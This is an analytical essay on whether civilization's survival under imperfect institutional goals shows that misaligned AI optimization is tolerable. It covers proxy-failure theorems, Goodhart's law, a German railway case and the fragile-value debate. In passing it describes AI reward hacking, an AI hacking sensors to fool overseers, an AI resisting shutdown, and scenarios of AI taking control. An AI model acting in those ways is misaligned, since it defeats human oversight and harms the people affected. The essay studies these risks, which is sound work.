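# Does civilization's survival under imperfect values show that misaligned optimization can be tolerated?

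## The argument from civilization's survival

Companies, governments and markets pursue profit, votes and output, none of which is quite what people want from them, yet civilization has survived. Some people cite this survival in the debate over whether advanced artificial intelligence (AI) could destroy humanity or permanently take away its control over the future. They argue that institutions already have more power than any person and somewhat wrong goals, so humanity could probably also live with AI systems whose goals are somewhat wrong. Critics reply that a somewhat wrong goal does more damage as the power behind it grows.

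### A railway and its punctuality figure

Deutsche Bahn, Germany's state-owned railway, publishes the share of its long-distance trains that arrive on time. It counts a train as on time if it is less than six minutes late, according to the German broadcaster DW, and in autumn 2025 the figure fell to a record low of 55%. The figure excludes canceled trains. In 2025 the news magazine *Der Spiegel*, drawing on internal memoranda and staff group chats, reported that to raise the figure, the company was canceling trains that could have run. Logan's *DB accused of cancelling delayed trains to improve punctuality stats* describes two of the cases. On September 16 the company canceled an express from Munich to Hamburg, citing short-notice staff shortages. Five days earlier it had canceled a delayed express at Cologne. Staff told the magazine that both trains then continued to their destinations without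 passengers.

Deutsche Bahn denies that it generally cancels delayed trains to improve the statistics. It conceded that it sometimes cancels a train early, and it defended both September decisions by saying that passengers had other ways to travel. In a written statement for NPR's *Germany's train service is one of Europe's worst* (2025), it added that *Der Spiegel* had relied on dispatchers' chat messages rather than the data behind the statistics.

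Whatever the truth about those trains, a railway that leaves canceled trains out of its punctuality figure can raise that figure by canceling late ones. Suppose it schedules 100 trains and 60 arrive on time. If it cancels ten of the 40 late trains, 60 out of 90 are on time, and punctuality rises from 60% to 67%. No passenger arrives any earlier, and the people booked on those ten trains have to find another way home. NPR's reporter rode from Munich to Berlin on a train carrying double its capacity because the company had canceled another, fully booked express at the last minute. Half the passengers had been standing for more than four hours and could not reach the toilet. That cancellation may have had nothing to do with statistics, but the canceled train would still have been left out of the punctuality figure.

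Later figures show how tracking punctuality alone can miss a rise in cancellations. In the first half of 2026, 58.7% of long-distance trains were on time, according to dpa-AFX's *Bahnchefin* (2026). Over the same months, 8% of long-distance trains were cancelled for all or part of their route, up three percentage points, according to dpa-AFX's *Deutsche Bahn* (2026). These figures do not show that cancellations improved punctuality, since a neglected network will also produce cancellations.

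Most of the debate's terms apply to this case. *True value* is what the people concerned care about, all things considered, whether or not anyone can write it down. For passengers, that means getting where they are going roughly when they planned to, without standing for four hours. The punctuality figure is a *proxy*, a measurable or simplified stand-in that an agent or institution pursues in place of true value. Canceled trains are an *unmentioned feature* because they matter to true value but do not appear in the proxy. An agent is *misaligned* if it pursues a goal that differs even slightly from true value. *Optimization power* is how strongly an agent can push the world toward states that score high on its goal. A board that can redraw the national timetable has more of it than a dispatcher who can cancel one train. A *restraint* is anything outside an institution's goal that limits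 how far it pursues that goal, such as law, rivals or reluctant staff. In the German case, the restraints included employees who talked to reporters.

*Goodhart's law* is the observation that a measure tends to stop being a good measure once it becomes a target. The AI counterpart of the empty trains is *reward hacking*, in which an AI system scores well on its training or test measure in a way its designers did not want. Researchers use both terms for claims of different strength. *When Can Proxies Improve the Sample Complexity of Preference Learning?*, a machine-learning paper, describes reward hacking as the problem that maximizing a proxy reward does not necessarily increase the true reward. On that description, pursuing the proxy might merely stop helping. Karwowski, Hayman and colleagues take Goodhart's law to predict that, past some critical point, further optimization of an imperfect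 proxy lowers performance on the true objective. *Proxy failure* here means only this worse case, in which pursuing a proxy further reduces true value. A railway with an uninformative performance figure therefore has a proxy failure only if efforts to raise the figure leave its passengers worse off.

### The argument in premises

Written out, the argument from survival runs as follows.

1. Institutions such as companies, governments and markets are goal-directed, and they are far more capable than any individual.
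2. Their goals are misaligned.
3. The result has been many problems, some of them terrible, but no irrecoverable catastrophe.
4. Advanced AI systems would resemble these institutions in the respects that matter.
5. Therefore humanity can tolerate misaligned optimization.

The third premise depends on the difference between recoverable disasters and irrecoverable catastrophes. A *recoverable disaster* is a great harm, such as a famine or a war, after which civilization can still rebuild and correct itself. An *irrecoverable catastrophe* is human extinction or a permanent loss of humanity's ability to shape its future. Such a loss need not kill anyone. People might legally own the whole economy but find it harder every year to get the outcomes they want from it. Premise 3 is compatible with every famine and war in history, because it denies only that misaligned institutions have caused an irrecoverable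 catastrophe.

Trial and error works on disasters that people can recover from. If a railway discovers that its punctuality figure rewards cancellations, it can start counting canceled trains as late, and the passengers it stranded can benefit from the change. After an extinction, nobody is left to revise the measure. A long record of repaired mistakes is therefore good evidence about mistakes that leave time for repair, but much weaker evidence about mistakes that don't.

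### Grace's corporations

In *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (2022), published on the site of the research group AI Impacts, Katja Grace lays out the usual argument for worrying about AI and then lists gaps in it. ("X-risk" is short for existential risk, the risk of irrecoverable catastrophe.) The last gap is that the argument "proves too much". To show this, Grace restates the whole argument with "corporations" in place of "AI systems".

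The rewritten case has three steps. The first is that any given corporation is likely to be goal-directed. Goal-directed behavior is valuable, and a system with some tendency to pursue goals may face pressure to pursue them more consistently, because inconsistency wastes opportunities.

The second step is that the outcomes such corporations want will probably be about as bad, by human standards, as an empty universe. Grace carries over three reasons. First, useful goals that would not be deadly if fully pursued seem hard to find. Nobody has a usable way to specify human goals, most other goals give whoever holds them a reason to seize control of everything, and value may be "fragile", so that an agent with values merely similar to human ones would create a future worth almost nothing. Second, goals that are useful for a while but eventually deadly are easy to find. A corporation whose sole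 objective is revenue might do well for its owners for years, until it had enough influence to pursue revenue in ways that blatantly harm society. Third, even if humanity settled on an acceptable goal, nobody knows how to give a corporation that goal and ensure that it keeps it.

The third step is that if most goal-directed corporations have bad goals, the future will very likely be bad, because corporations would be able to take control of it from humans. They might do so quickly, through superior technology and scheming or through a cycle of self-improvement, or slowly, by using their greater intelligence to accumulate power and resources.

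One of the reasons in the corporate version still refers to machine-learning training, and Grace acknowledges that a couple of pieces do not carry over, but judges that they are not essential. The rest reads as a fair description of why people complain about large companies, yet few people think that companies are about to end the human race. Grace thinks a world in which the objection holds would look something like the present one, where large and powerful systems have goals that are clearly not human goals but overlap with them enough that many people are glad the systems exist.

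Logically, the corporation argument establishes less than the numbered argument above. It shows that the stated steps of the case for AI risk are insufficient, since the same steps lead to a conclusion about corporations that nearly everyone rejects, but a further step might repair the case. Grace suggests this step might be that corporations consist of humans, who can rein them in, and may not be smart or coherent enough to be deadly. Grace replies that the case for AI risk then has to mention those differences and show that they hold. This shifts the burden of proof but leaves the conclusion about AI open. Grace does not claim that the argument proves AI is safe, and ends the essay by guessing that enough of the uncertainties might resolve in dangerous directions for existential risk from AI to be "a reasonable concern", though Grace did not see how anyone could come to think it overwhelmingly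 likely.

In *Response to Katja Grace's AI x-risk counterarguments*, Jenner and Treutlein (2022) answered the challenge to name a difference by pointing to power. Corporations, they argued, have no clear way of becoming more powerful than humanity. Each contains a small part of the human population, its members only partly share its aims, and coordinating them is difficult. AI developers, by contrast, will in their view keep building more capable systems until some could overpower everyone. If that is right, premise 4 fails where the argument most depends on it.

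Premise 1 also has a weakness, because a system can tend to bring about an outcome without taking every opportunity to do so. Grace calls such systems "pseudo-agents" and places them on something like a spectrum, from a thermostat to a machine that would build a mining empire to keep one room at 68 degrees. Deutsche Bahn, for example, pursues punctuality some of the time, in some of its offices. If most institutions are near the thermostat end, their record shows that the world can survive halfhearted pursuit of the wrong goals. That doesn't settle whether AI systems would be equally halfhearted, though Grace thought commercial incentives might well keep them so, because customers do not want a product with ruinous side effects.

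### Three conclusions

"Misaligned optimization can be tolerated" could mean any of three things. In each, "harmless" means only that no irrecoverable catastrophe follows. Lesser harms, such as standing for four hours on the way to Berlin, do not bear on the argument.

- Some misalignment is harmless.
- Misalignment is harmless at today's level of power.
- Misalignment is harmless at any level of power.

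A single example, such as the railway, is enough to show that some misalignment is harmless. This matters because people sometimes write as though any gap between an agent's goal and true value must end in ruin. Grace argues separately that small errors in an AI system's values may be tolerable, which would extend the claim from institutions to machines.

The claim about today's level of power needs much more evidence. It covers every powerful institution with a wrong goal, including those that command armies, and supporting it requires a record long enough to rule out a rare disaster. Most of the record also comes from times when institutions could do much less than they can now. A kingdom's survival under bad kings when armies fought with swords is weak evidence that a state with modern weapons would survive bad rulers.

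No company or government has ever been stronger than the rest of humanity combined, so civilization's survival so far cannot directly show that misalignment is harmless at every level of power. That conclusion requires assuming either that the damage from a wrong goal does not grow with the power behind it, or that restraints grow at least as fast. People who fear AI are mostly afraid of systems much more powerful than any present institution, so a conclusion limited to today's level of power does not address that fear.

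### Help now, harm later

The main counterargument is that pursuing a proxy can help for a long time and then begin to harm. It came up in the discussion beneath Jenner and Treutlein's reply, after one participant observed that companies sometimes trick their customers but that life in a modern capitalist economy is still far better than life in the Stone Age. A commenter replied that humanity may currently be in a range where optimizing proxies harder still improves the true objective, but that this could change with more optimization, so that the whole path would follow an inverted U. The commenter gave the example of marketing by AI systems with superhuman powers of persuasion. Other AI systems might balance them out by shielding people from advertisements and writing honest reviews, or everyone might eventually encounter persuasion that does irreparable damage. The commenter added that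 things could also turn out better than expected if the ability to keep AI systems in check grows faster than their dangerous capabilities.

People who train chatbots know this pattern well. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* covers a method in which a second model, trained to predict what people will like, scores a chatbot's answers. The score is a proxy for the real quality of the answers. With too much optimization, the score keeps rising while the quality peaks and then declines.

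Survival alone does not show whether true value follows an inverted U or rises steadily as a proxy is optimized harder. As a hypothetical example, let *p* be the optimization power behind a proxy. In one world, true value equals *p*, so more optimization is always better. In a second world, it equals *p* − *p*²/100. At *p* = 5, true value is 5 in the first world and 4.75 in the second, and in both it has been rising for as long as anyone remembers. But in the second world it peaks at 25 when *p* = 50, returns to zero at *p* = 100, and falls to −200 by *p* = 200. People living at *p* = 5 in either world could truthfully report that pursuing proxies had served them well. To find out which world they were in, they would have to notice that each further step brought slightly less value than the one before (at *p* = 5 the slope has dropped from 1 to 0.9), or understand the mechanism well enough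 to know that the curve must bend.

The inverted U is only a conjecture about civilization. Even if there is a peak, the conjecture doesn't specify where it lies, and a proxy that left out nothing important might never reach one. Mathematical models and experiments on AI systems can show when further optimization starts to reduce true value, and how much error in the goal is needed for that to happen. Evidence on whether the human record is any guide to what more powerful systems would do comes from studies of schools, hospitals and firms, the history of disasters and of the restraints on them, and the statistics of survival.

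## Models in which the proxy leaves out something valuable

The simplest way for a proxy to go wrong is to leave out something valuable. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) analyzes what happens to whatever is omitted when an optimizer pursues such a proxy as far as resources allow. The paper is about a person instructing a robot, but the mathematics applies equally to a ministry that pursues output or a university that pursues publications.

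### What full optimization does to an unmentioned feature

In the model, the state of the world is a list of numbers, *s* = (*s*₁, …, *s*ₙ), one for each feature that people care about. Each feature *i* has a lowest possible level, *b*ᵢ. True value, *U*(*s*), rises whenever one feature rises and the others stay the same. Resources are limited, so a state is feasible only if *C*(*s*) ≤ 0, where *C* also rises with every feature. The proxy, *P*(*s*), depends on only some of the features and rises with each of those. An optimizer moves the world from its starting state through feasible states until the proxy is as high as possible.

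Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell proved that if this process settles on a final state, every feature the proxy omits is at its lowest possible level there. Suppose one of those features were still above its minimum. Reducing it slightly would free some resources without changing the proxy. The optimizer could raise the proxy by spending those resources on a feature that the proxy counts, so the proxy would not yet be at its maximum.

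Let *s*\* be the final state, and suppose that *s*\*ₖ > *b*ₖ for some unmentioned feature *k*. Subtract a small amount ε from feature *k*. *P* stays the same because it ignores *k*, and *C* falls because it increases with every feature. Since *C* is continuous, the optimizer can now add some small δ > 0 to a feature *j* that the proxy counts and still keep *C* ≤ 0. The new state satisfies the constraint and has a higher *P*, which contradicts the assumption that *s*\* maximized *P*. The proof doesn't depend on true value, so the optimizer will reduce feature *k* all the way to *b*ₖ for a tiny gain in feature *j*, however much people care about *k*.

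Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate the model with a website that recommends content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, and true value is the sum of the site's scores on these four features. Users have limited attention, so the squares of the four scores cannot add up to more than 100. Well-being is extremely hard to measure, and the designers settle on revenue and engagement quality as their proxy. As they optimize this proxy, true value rises at first, levels off, and then falls below its starting point. The same happens with every other pair of features. If no feature can go below zero, the best possible site scores 5 on each, for a total of 20. A site that maximizes the sum of revenue and engagement quality scores about 7.1 on each of those and zero on the other two, for a total of about 14.1.

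The result depends heavily on the assumptions that value and cost both rise as any feature increases. In the published NeurIPS reviews of *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2020), one referee complained that these assumptions "are doing a lot of work" without much discussion. The cost assumption is the more doubtful one for human institutions. It implies that increasing a feature the proxy leaves out always uses up resources the optimizer could have spent on the proxy. But a factory that pursues output may get more of it from workers who are healthy and awake, so up to a point it will protect their health even if its production figures ignore health. The theorem applies only beyond that point, where more health would mean less output.

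People inside institutions also have their own reasons to stop short. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018), in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, observe that human agents are naturally reluctant to do things their community considers wrong, even when their contract does not mention those things. An optimizer that neither needed healthy people nor had this reluctance would have no reason to stop.

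### Two societies with the same proxy

The philosopher Sven Neth examines the model with a small example in *Against Proxy Optimization* (2026). Suppose people care about happiness, *x*, and beauty, *y*, and true value is *x* + *y*. Neither feature can fall below zero, and resources limit them to combinations with 2ˣ + 2ʸ ≤ 20. Beauty is hard to measure, so the proxy is *x* alone.

The best feasible state divides the resources evenly, so 2ˣ = 2ʸ = 10. Each feature is then about 3.32, and true value is about 6.64. Fully optimizing the proxy instead reduces beauty to zero. Since 2⁰ = 1, that leaves 2ˣ = 19, so happiness and true value both end at about 4.25.

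Whether this is a loss depends on where the society began. A society that starts at (3, 3) has a true value of 6 and ends up worse off. One that starts at (2, 2) has a true value of 4 and ends up slightly better off. Both have idle resources at the start. The model does not specify a route, but suppose that each society first spends its idle resources on happiness and only then starts to give up beauty:

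| Stage | First society (*x*, *y*) | True value | Second society (*x*, *y*) | True value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | (3, 3) | 6 | (2, 2) | 4 |
| Idle resources spent | (3.58, 3) | 6.58 | (4, 2) | 6 |
| Beauty at 2 | (4, 2) | 6 | (4, 2) | 6 |
| Beauty at 1 | (4.17, 1) | 5.17 | (4.17, 1) | 5.17 |
| Beauty at 0 | (4.25, 0) | 4.25 | (4.25, 0) | 4.25 |

Once the idle resources run out, each further unit of happiness requires giving up 2ˣ/2ʸ units of beauty. That amount is 1.5 when the first society begins to make this trade, 4 when either society reaches (4, 2), and 19 by the end.

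The second society is more relevant to the survival argument. By the end of the process, pursuing happiness has left its people better off than their ancestors, even though the society has lost all its beauty and, with it, most of what it had gained by the time it reached (4, 2). A civilization that is better off than it used to be may therefore be well past the point where pursuing its proxies began to do harm.

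In the second society, an optimizer of unlimited strength pursues an incomplete proxy all the way, and people still come out ahead. This also counts against the view that any omission must end in ruin. But people come out ahead only because beauty cannot fall below zero. If it could fall to −10, happiness would end at about 4.32 and true value at about −5.7, a heavy loss for both societies. The damage an omission can do therefore depends on how bad the omitted feature can get. Civilization's record contains little evidence about that, because nobody has yet pushed the features that matter most, such as human survival, to their lowest level.

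### How far true value can fall

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also proposed compactness as a condition under which full optimization must do harm. It requires that, for every level of true value *u*, the set of states worth at least *u* and with a cost of zero or less is closed and bounded, even when the lowest levels *b*ᵢ are ignored. Loosely, anyone who keeps changing the world in one direction must eventually run out of resources or drop below *u*. Neth's example satisfies the condition. Happiness can never exceed 4.32, because 2ˣ cannot exceed 20, so an endless decline in beauty would eventually bring the total below any level.

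They proved that, under compactness, fully optimizing any incomplete proxy lowers true value to *u* or below, for any *u*, if a feature the proxy omits can fall far enough. The converse also holds, so the guarantee fails without compactness. Diminishing returns are the main reason to expect compactness. If each additional unit of resources devoted to a feature adds less and less value, trades that were worthwhile at first eventually stop being so.

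The first of Neth's two objections is that the guarantee depends on how far the unmentioned features can fall, and they may not be able to fall far enough. The society that started at (2, 2) satisfies compactness and still gains, so in this respect compactness is too weak to explain proxy failure.

In another respect, the compactness condition is too strong, because it excludes every measure of value that has a worst possible level. Suppose true value never falls below some number *m*. Then every state that satisfies the constraint is worth at least *m*. Once the lowest levels *b*ᵢ are ignored, those states form an unbounded set, so compactness fails. Neth shows that this has little to do with proxy failure by replacing *x* + *y* with 1/(1 + e^−(*x*+*y*)), which ranks all states in the same order but always lies between 0 and 1. The best state is the same, and pursuing *x* alone still leads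 to the same corner, but compactness no longer holds. This matters for the debate about catastrophe, because someone who considers extinction the worst possible outcome, and gives it a fixed value, cannot use compactness to argue that a proxy will lead there.

Omission can also be entirely harmless. In another of Neth's examples, resources limit a society to *x* + *y* ≤ 5, true value is *x* + 2*y*, and the proxy is *y*. The optimizer drives *x* to its minimum, as the theorem requires. But a perfectly informed planner would do the same, because a unit of *y* uses no more resources than a unit of *x* and is worth twice as much.

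### What balance adds

Neth replaces compactness with two conditions about how much the unmentioned features matter. *Minimal Balance* holds if, in every feasible state where true value is highest, at least one unmentioned feature is above its lowest level. Fully optimizing the proxy puts all of them at their lowest level, so under Minimal Balance it always misses the best state. The condition doesn't require people to agree on a numerical scale of value, or even on how to rank most states, as long as some state is best. Neth defends it by comparing features to parties negotiating over limited resources, and argues that a reasonable settlement would give something to at least one absent party.

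Fully optimizing a proxy can miss the best state and still improve on the present, as it does for the society at (2, 2). It must leave society worse off than today if a condition called *Actual Balance* holds. The condition is that some feature the proxy omits is above its lowest level today, and every feasible state with that feature at its lowest level is worse than today's state. Applying it requires a ranking of states but no numerical scale. The condition holds at (3, 3), since no feasible state without beauty is worth more than 4.25, and it fails at (2, 2). For a society with equal amounts of happiness and beauty, it holds above about 2.12 of each.

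Neth's everyday example is an academic department that maximizes its publication count. It might do better research overall by publishing more papers that are each slightly less significant. But if the significance of its papers fell to the minimum, no number of papers would make up for the loss.

Actual Balance nearly assumes its conclusion. If losing a feature would make the world worse than it is now, and a theorem shows that the optimizer will eliminate that feature, it follows immediately that the optimizer will make the world worse than it is now. The argument therefore depends on whether the omitted features matter that much, and some clearly do. One example is the number of people alive, which is above its minimum today. Few people would prefer a world with nobody in it to the present one, whatever else the available resources could provide. If a proxy ignored that number, and if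 keeping people alive always took resources that the optimizer could use elsewhere, full optimization would end in extinction. Defenders of the survival argument can accept this and reply that no real institution optimizes so completely, or that institutions need people. Both replies are about the optimizer and give no reason to think that the proxy is good enough.

All these results concern where optimization ends, and Neth acknowledges that nobody can calculate when harm begins without further assumptions about the route. In the table, true value starts to fall after the first society has raised its proxy by 0.58 and the second by 2. On a more wasteful route, it could fall from the first step. Centuries of survival under imperfect proxies are therefore consistent with the theorems, whether harm is near or far. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) find a similar pattern in a different model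 in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*. In their model, very capable pursuit of a fixed goal about outcomes tends toward catastrophe, but limiting the agent's capability by the right amount produces gains.

### Changing the proxy, adding proxies and stopping

Societies usually revise the measures they pursue, as when railways change their targets or voters replace their governments. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that such revisions can help. In their extended model, a person inspects the world at regular intervals and gives the optimizer a new proxy, made up of the features that currently yield the most value per unit of resources. This guarantees improvement as long as those features continue to yield more than the rest, provided the optimizer wastes nothing and moves slowly compared with the revisions. If it may waste resources, improvement is no longer guaranteed, and the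 only safe instruction is to switch it off immediately, because it could sacrifice a great deal of a feature the proxy leaves out for a negligible gain in the proxy.

A stronger result requires the optimizer to leave all unmentioned features unchanged. In Neth's example, the first society would stop at (3.58, 3) under this rule alone, with a true value of 6.58 out of a possible 6.64. If each new proxy also pairs the feature that yields the most value per unit of resources with the one that yields the least, the world eventually reaches the best state its resources allow.

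Neth objects that people use proxies because they cannot measure everything that matters. To choose the right features at each revision, they would have to measure every feature at some point and know how much true value depends on each. Anyone who knew that much could pursue true value directly. One NeurIPS referee made the same point and added that holding features constant can itself do damage. If the proxy doesn't mention the height of a growing tree, the optimizer has to keep cutting the tree to hold it at its present height.

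The requirement that the optimizer move slowly may limit what the survival argument shows. Governments and companies often take years to change the world much, which gives voters, courts and customers time to object and get the measure changed. If this is how civilization has coped with bad proxies, its record is a poor guide to optimizers that move too fast for people to object in time.

Another remedy is to use several proxies and require good results on all of them. Governments can track inequality and health alongside economic output, for example. This helps if one measure covers what another misses, but a feature that nobody can measure will be missing from all of them. Machine-learning researchers have tried a version of this by having several models judge an AI system's answers. *Helping or Herding?* (2023) reports that groups of judges reduce reward hacking but do not eliminate it.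 In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026), a group of judges kept awarding higher scores during extended training even as the system's accuracy on math problems declined. The system seemed to find tricks that worked on all the judges at once.

Stopping when things get worse requires much less knowledge. People pursue the best proxy they have, stop if true value begins to fall, and look for a better proxy. They need to know only whether life is improving, not by how much or why. On the routes in the table, this rule would stop the first society at 6.58 and the second at 6. Neither is the best state, but both are better than where the societies started. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) gives the rule some support. It proves that, under certain conditions, true reward has at most one turning point as pressure on the proxy increases, so if true reward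 rises and then starts to fall, more pressure will not make it recover.

People often cannot tell whether true value is rising or falling. It may depend on things they do not measure, and a policy's effects may take years to appear. Other events can also raise or lower it, as neglected tracks may have done on Germany's railway. Neth points out that even when people notice a decline, they may have legal or institutional reasons to continue, and an AI system might resist being switched off. Neth still considers stopping a plausible remedy, and thinks it is easier to ensure that AI systems accept being stopped than to build an ideal proxy for every situation. But stopping, like any form of trial and error, helps only against harm that people notice in time.

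### Proxies that leave nothing out

A proxy can count every feature and still give some of them the wrong weight. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) studies this case using the frontier, the set of states where raising one feature means lowering another. It proves that if the possible states are bounded and some state on the frontier is terrible, then there is a proxy that rises with every feature and still leads to that state. In its example, an AI system runs a restaurant and cares about both the number of meals it serves and the satisfaction of its customers. With the wrong weights, it could sacrifice satisfaction completely and serve as many cheap meals as possible.

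In Neth's example, the damage depends on how wrong the proxy's weights are. If the proxy is 20*x* + *y*, the society still ends with no beauty, because even as the last of the beauty is given up, another unit of happiness adds 20 to the proxy and the lost beauty subtracts only 19. If the proxy is 2*x* + *y*, the society ends at about (3.74, 2.74). True value there is about 6.47, less than 3% below the best possible, compared with 36% below when the proxy leaves beauty out. Doubling the weight of one feature is a substantial error, but in this world it does almost no damage. This fits Grace's view that small errors in an AI system's values may be tolerable. On a frontier with a different shape, the same error could do far more damage. Cross and colleagues stress that they have shown only that catastrophic proxies exist, not how likely training is to produce one.

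An agent may also treat a means as an end. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) gives an example in which a slight confusion of this kind leads to the worst possible result. The agent moves among three states. It spends most of its time in a common state, where it gets no reward. Each attempt to leave succeeds with a small probability, ε, and takes the agent to a stepping stone, where it gets a reward of −1 per step. From there it can stay or move on to the goal, which gives a large reward, *M*, and returns it to the common state. The best policy is always to keep moving.

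Suppose *M*, the reward for reaching the goal, is 100 and ε is 1/100. A full round then takes 102 steps on average and earns 99, or about 0.97 per step. Now suppose the proxy reward for the stepping stone is 5 instead of −1, because reaching it is a sign of progress. A full round earns a proxy reward of 105, or about 1.03 per step, but staying on the stepping stone earns 5 per step forever. An agent that maximizes the proxy reward therefore stays there, and its true reward is −1 per step, the lowest possible average. Any proxy reward above about 0.99 for the stepping stone has the same effect.

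A machine that learns its goal from people's choices can easily make this kind of error. Someone who picks vegetables over ice cream may enjoy vegetables, or may dislike them and want to be healthy. A common learning method treats the choice as evidence of what the person finds rewarding in itself. Marklund and colleagues prove that if people compare only single steps but choose with the future in mind, the method learns to reward each state entirely for what it leads to.

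The paper reports the same pattern in an experiment with the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*, in which the player has to use a ladder to get a key. Completing the level ends the reward, but a player can reach the top of the ladder again and again. An agent trained with a reward function learned from human feedback stayed on the top rung indefinitely. The paper also describes a hypothetical AI therapist for people with obsessive-compulsive disorder. Treatment often begins by asking patients to resist a compulsion for perhaps a minute, and then for longer. A system that earned reward for each short success, and lost its patients when they recovered, might never move on to the longer exercises. The company running it would presumably notice and correct this, but the system might then settle on some other intermediate step.

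In the general theorem, the proxy is a mixture, (1 − β)*r* + β*V*, where *r* is the true reward of a state, *V* is the long-run reward that the state leads to, and β is the degree of confusion. For any minimum β above zero, however small, an agent that maximizes the proxy will get the worst possible true reward if *M* is large enough and ε small enough. This result depends on choosing *M* and ε after the minimum β; if they are fixed first, a small enough β does no harm. The theorem covers only the three-state example, and the authors doubt that errors in real systems would take exactly this form. They expect trouble in environments where the goal gives a high reward but is hard to revisit, and where an easily repeated step toward it gives a below-average reward. Whether an error in an agent's goal is dangerous therefore depends on the environment as well as on the error.

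## Models of how much error strong optimization can bear

When a proxy omits a feature, full optimization drives that feature to its lowest level, but many errors in a goal are milder than an omission. If a proxy is nearly right about the value of every possible state of the world, even an unlimited optimizer can do little damage with it.

Let *U*(*s*) be the true value of a state *s* and *P*(*s*) its score on the proxy, and suppose that the two never differ by more than ε. Let *t* be the feasible state with the highest true value, and *c* the state that the optimizer chooses because it has the highest proxy score. Then:

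- *U*(*c*) ≥ *P*(*c*) − ε, because proxy and true value differ by at most ε at *c*.
- *P*(*c*) ≥ *P*(*t*), because no feasible state scores higher than *c*.
- *P*(*t*) ≥ *U*(*t*) − ε, because proxy and true value differ by at most ε at *t*.

Together these give *U*(*c*) ≥ *U*(*t*) − 2ε, so the optimizer loses at most 2ε of true value. Optimization power does not appear in this bound. If the best feasible state is better than today's state by more than 2ε, fully optimizing the proxy must improve on today's state.

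The actual loss can be much smaller than the bound. In Neth's example, the true value of a society is the sum of its happiness, *x*, and beauty, *y*, while the proxy is 2*x* + *y*. Dividing the proxy by 1.5 changes no choices and brings it within 1.42 of the true value in every feasible state. The bound on the loss is then 2.83, but the actual loss is only 0.17.

Grace gives a reason to think that people already live with differences of this kind. Human values vary, and might still vary after any amount of reflection, so they occupy a region of possible values. If an AI system's values fell inside that region, a future shaped by them should be no worse, in expectation, than one shaped by some other person's values.

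### Errors that are rare and large

Jenner and Treutlein accept the bound but doubt that it covers the errors they worry about. They expect a learned goal to be almost perfect in simple situations that people understand and completely wrong in some others. Their example is an AI system that hacks all the sensors people use to check on the world, so that everything looks fine. A goal learned from human ratings might score ordinary situations correctly and still score this one highly, because it would look good to the raters. Presumably everyone would dislike the hacked sensors if they knew about them, so the variety of human values is little guide to errors like this one.

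With such errors, the average error can be small even when ε is large. If a proxy is exactly right about 999,999 states and overrates one more by 100 points, its average error is 0.0001, but 2ε is 200. Tests on typical states measure something like the average error, but an optimizer picks the state with the highest score, which may be the one the proxy gets wrong.

Cross and colleagues illustrate the problem with a railway junction where two trains are approaching and an AI system controls two switches. People value the state in which both trains go straight at 0.9. If only one train turns, it loses time, and the state is worth 0.7 or 0.4 depending on the train. If both turn, they crash, and the state is worth 0. A proxy could match people's values in three of the four states but give the crash a score of 1. A system that maximized this proxy would crash the trains.

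Suppose the designers can guarantee only that the proxy is right about some share of all states. Cross and colleagues prove that if people consider no state perfect, a proxy that leads to the worst state can satisfy the guarantee if it permits even one mistake. Each additional switch doubles the number of possible settings, so a junction with 20 switches has more than a million, and the designers would have to rule out an error in every one. The requirement is looser if people consider some states perfect, because a catastrophic proxy would have to misjudge all of those as well. In a continuous world, no such guarantee is strict enough, however small the permitted error, because a sufficiently narrow spike in the proxy at the worst state will always fit within it.

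Like the theorem behind their restaurant example, these results show only that harmful proxies exist. Cross and colleagues describe the spiked proxy as not particularly natural, and expect that the most natural proxies would be well aligned under a strict guarantee. To calculate the danger, they would need to know how likely training is to produce each proxy. They suggest assuming that simpler proxies are more likely, but a proxy's simplicity depends on the language used to describe it.

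A larger example shows how a rare error can stay hidden. Suppose the true values of a million states are spread evenly between 0 and 0.9, and the proxy scores them all correctly. One more state is worth 0 but has a proxy score of 1. One of the optimizers that Cross and colleagues describe makes high-scoring states more likely by weighting each state by e^(*k* × score), where *k* is optimization power. The average true value then changes as follows:

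| Optimization power, *k* | Average true value |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.45 |
| 50 | 0.87 |
| 94 | 0.44 |
| 150 | 0.002 |

Until *k* reaches about 45, more power improves the average, and the worthless state has less than a 1% chance of occurring. A single wrong score among a million is enough to make the average rise and then fall as power increases.

### The dispute over fragile value

Researchers have argued for years about whether errors in an AI system's goal would be this damaging. Yudkowsky (2009), in *Value is Fragile*, claimed that a future will contain almost nothing of worth unless it is shaped by goals that inherit human values reliably and in detail. In one example, a mind with almost all human values except boredom, the desire not to do the same thing over and over, might spend the rest of time replaying a single, highly optimized experience. Another mind might want the feeling of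 having made a discovery or helped a friend without caring whether it had done either.

In the essay, Yudkowsky wrote "A single blow and all value shatters", but he added in the next sentence that not every blow would do this, though more than one possible blow would. He was claiming that some small changes to human values are fatal, which leaves open how many are harmless.

Grace objected that Yudkowsky's examples remove a whole component of value, so they are weak evidence about smaller errors. Human faces are fragile in the same sense, since a face without a nose no longer looks like a typical human face, yet image generators trained on photographs almost never leave out the nose. Grace suggested that a child drawing a face from memory might forget the nose, just as a person writing down human values from memory might forget boredom, but a system that learned from many examples might make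 neither mistake.

A blog post, *On the fragility of values*, similarly concludes that values are reasonably robust once someone has fully spelled them out, but fragile in their initial definition. One reply points out that the world can contain plenty of something that nobody is trying to maximize. The modern economy, for example, produces a great deal of carbon dioxide without aiming to. This is reassuring only about things that an optimizer would produce or need anyway.

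The AI safety researcher Nate Soares had a different objection to the comparison with faces. An image generator produces typical faces, but the concern about AI is what happens when a system pushes a learned concept to its extreme. "Wake me when the allegedly maximally-facelike image looks human," Soares wrote. Another participant replied that the image a generator treats as most probable is a perfectly normal face. Others thought this was the wrong test, because someone who wants an excellent essay doesn't want the most probable one. Jenner and Treutlein added that a system can copy faces because it has examples of them, but nobody has examples of superhuman performance to copy. The obvious alternative is to optimize an image against a model that recognizes faces, but the image such a model scores highest is not a face.

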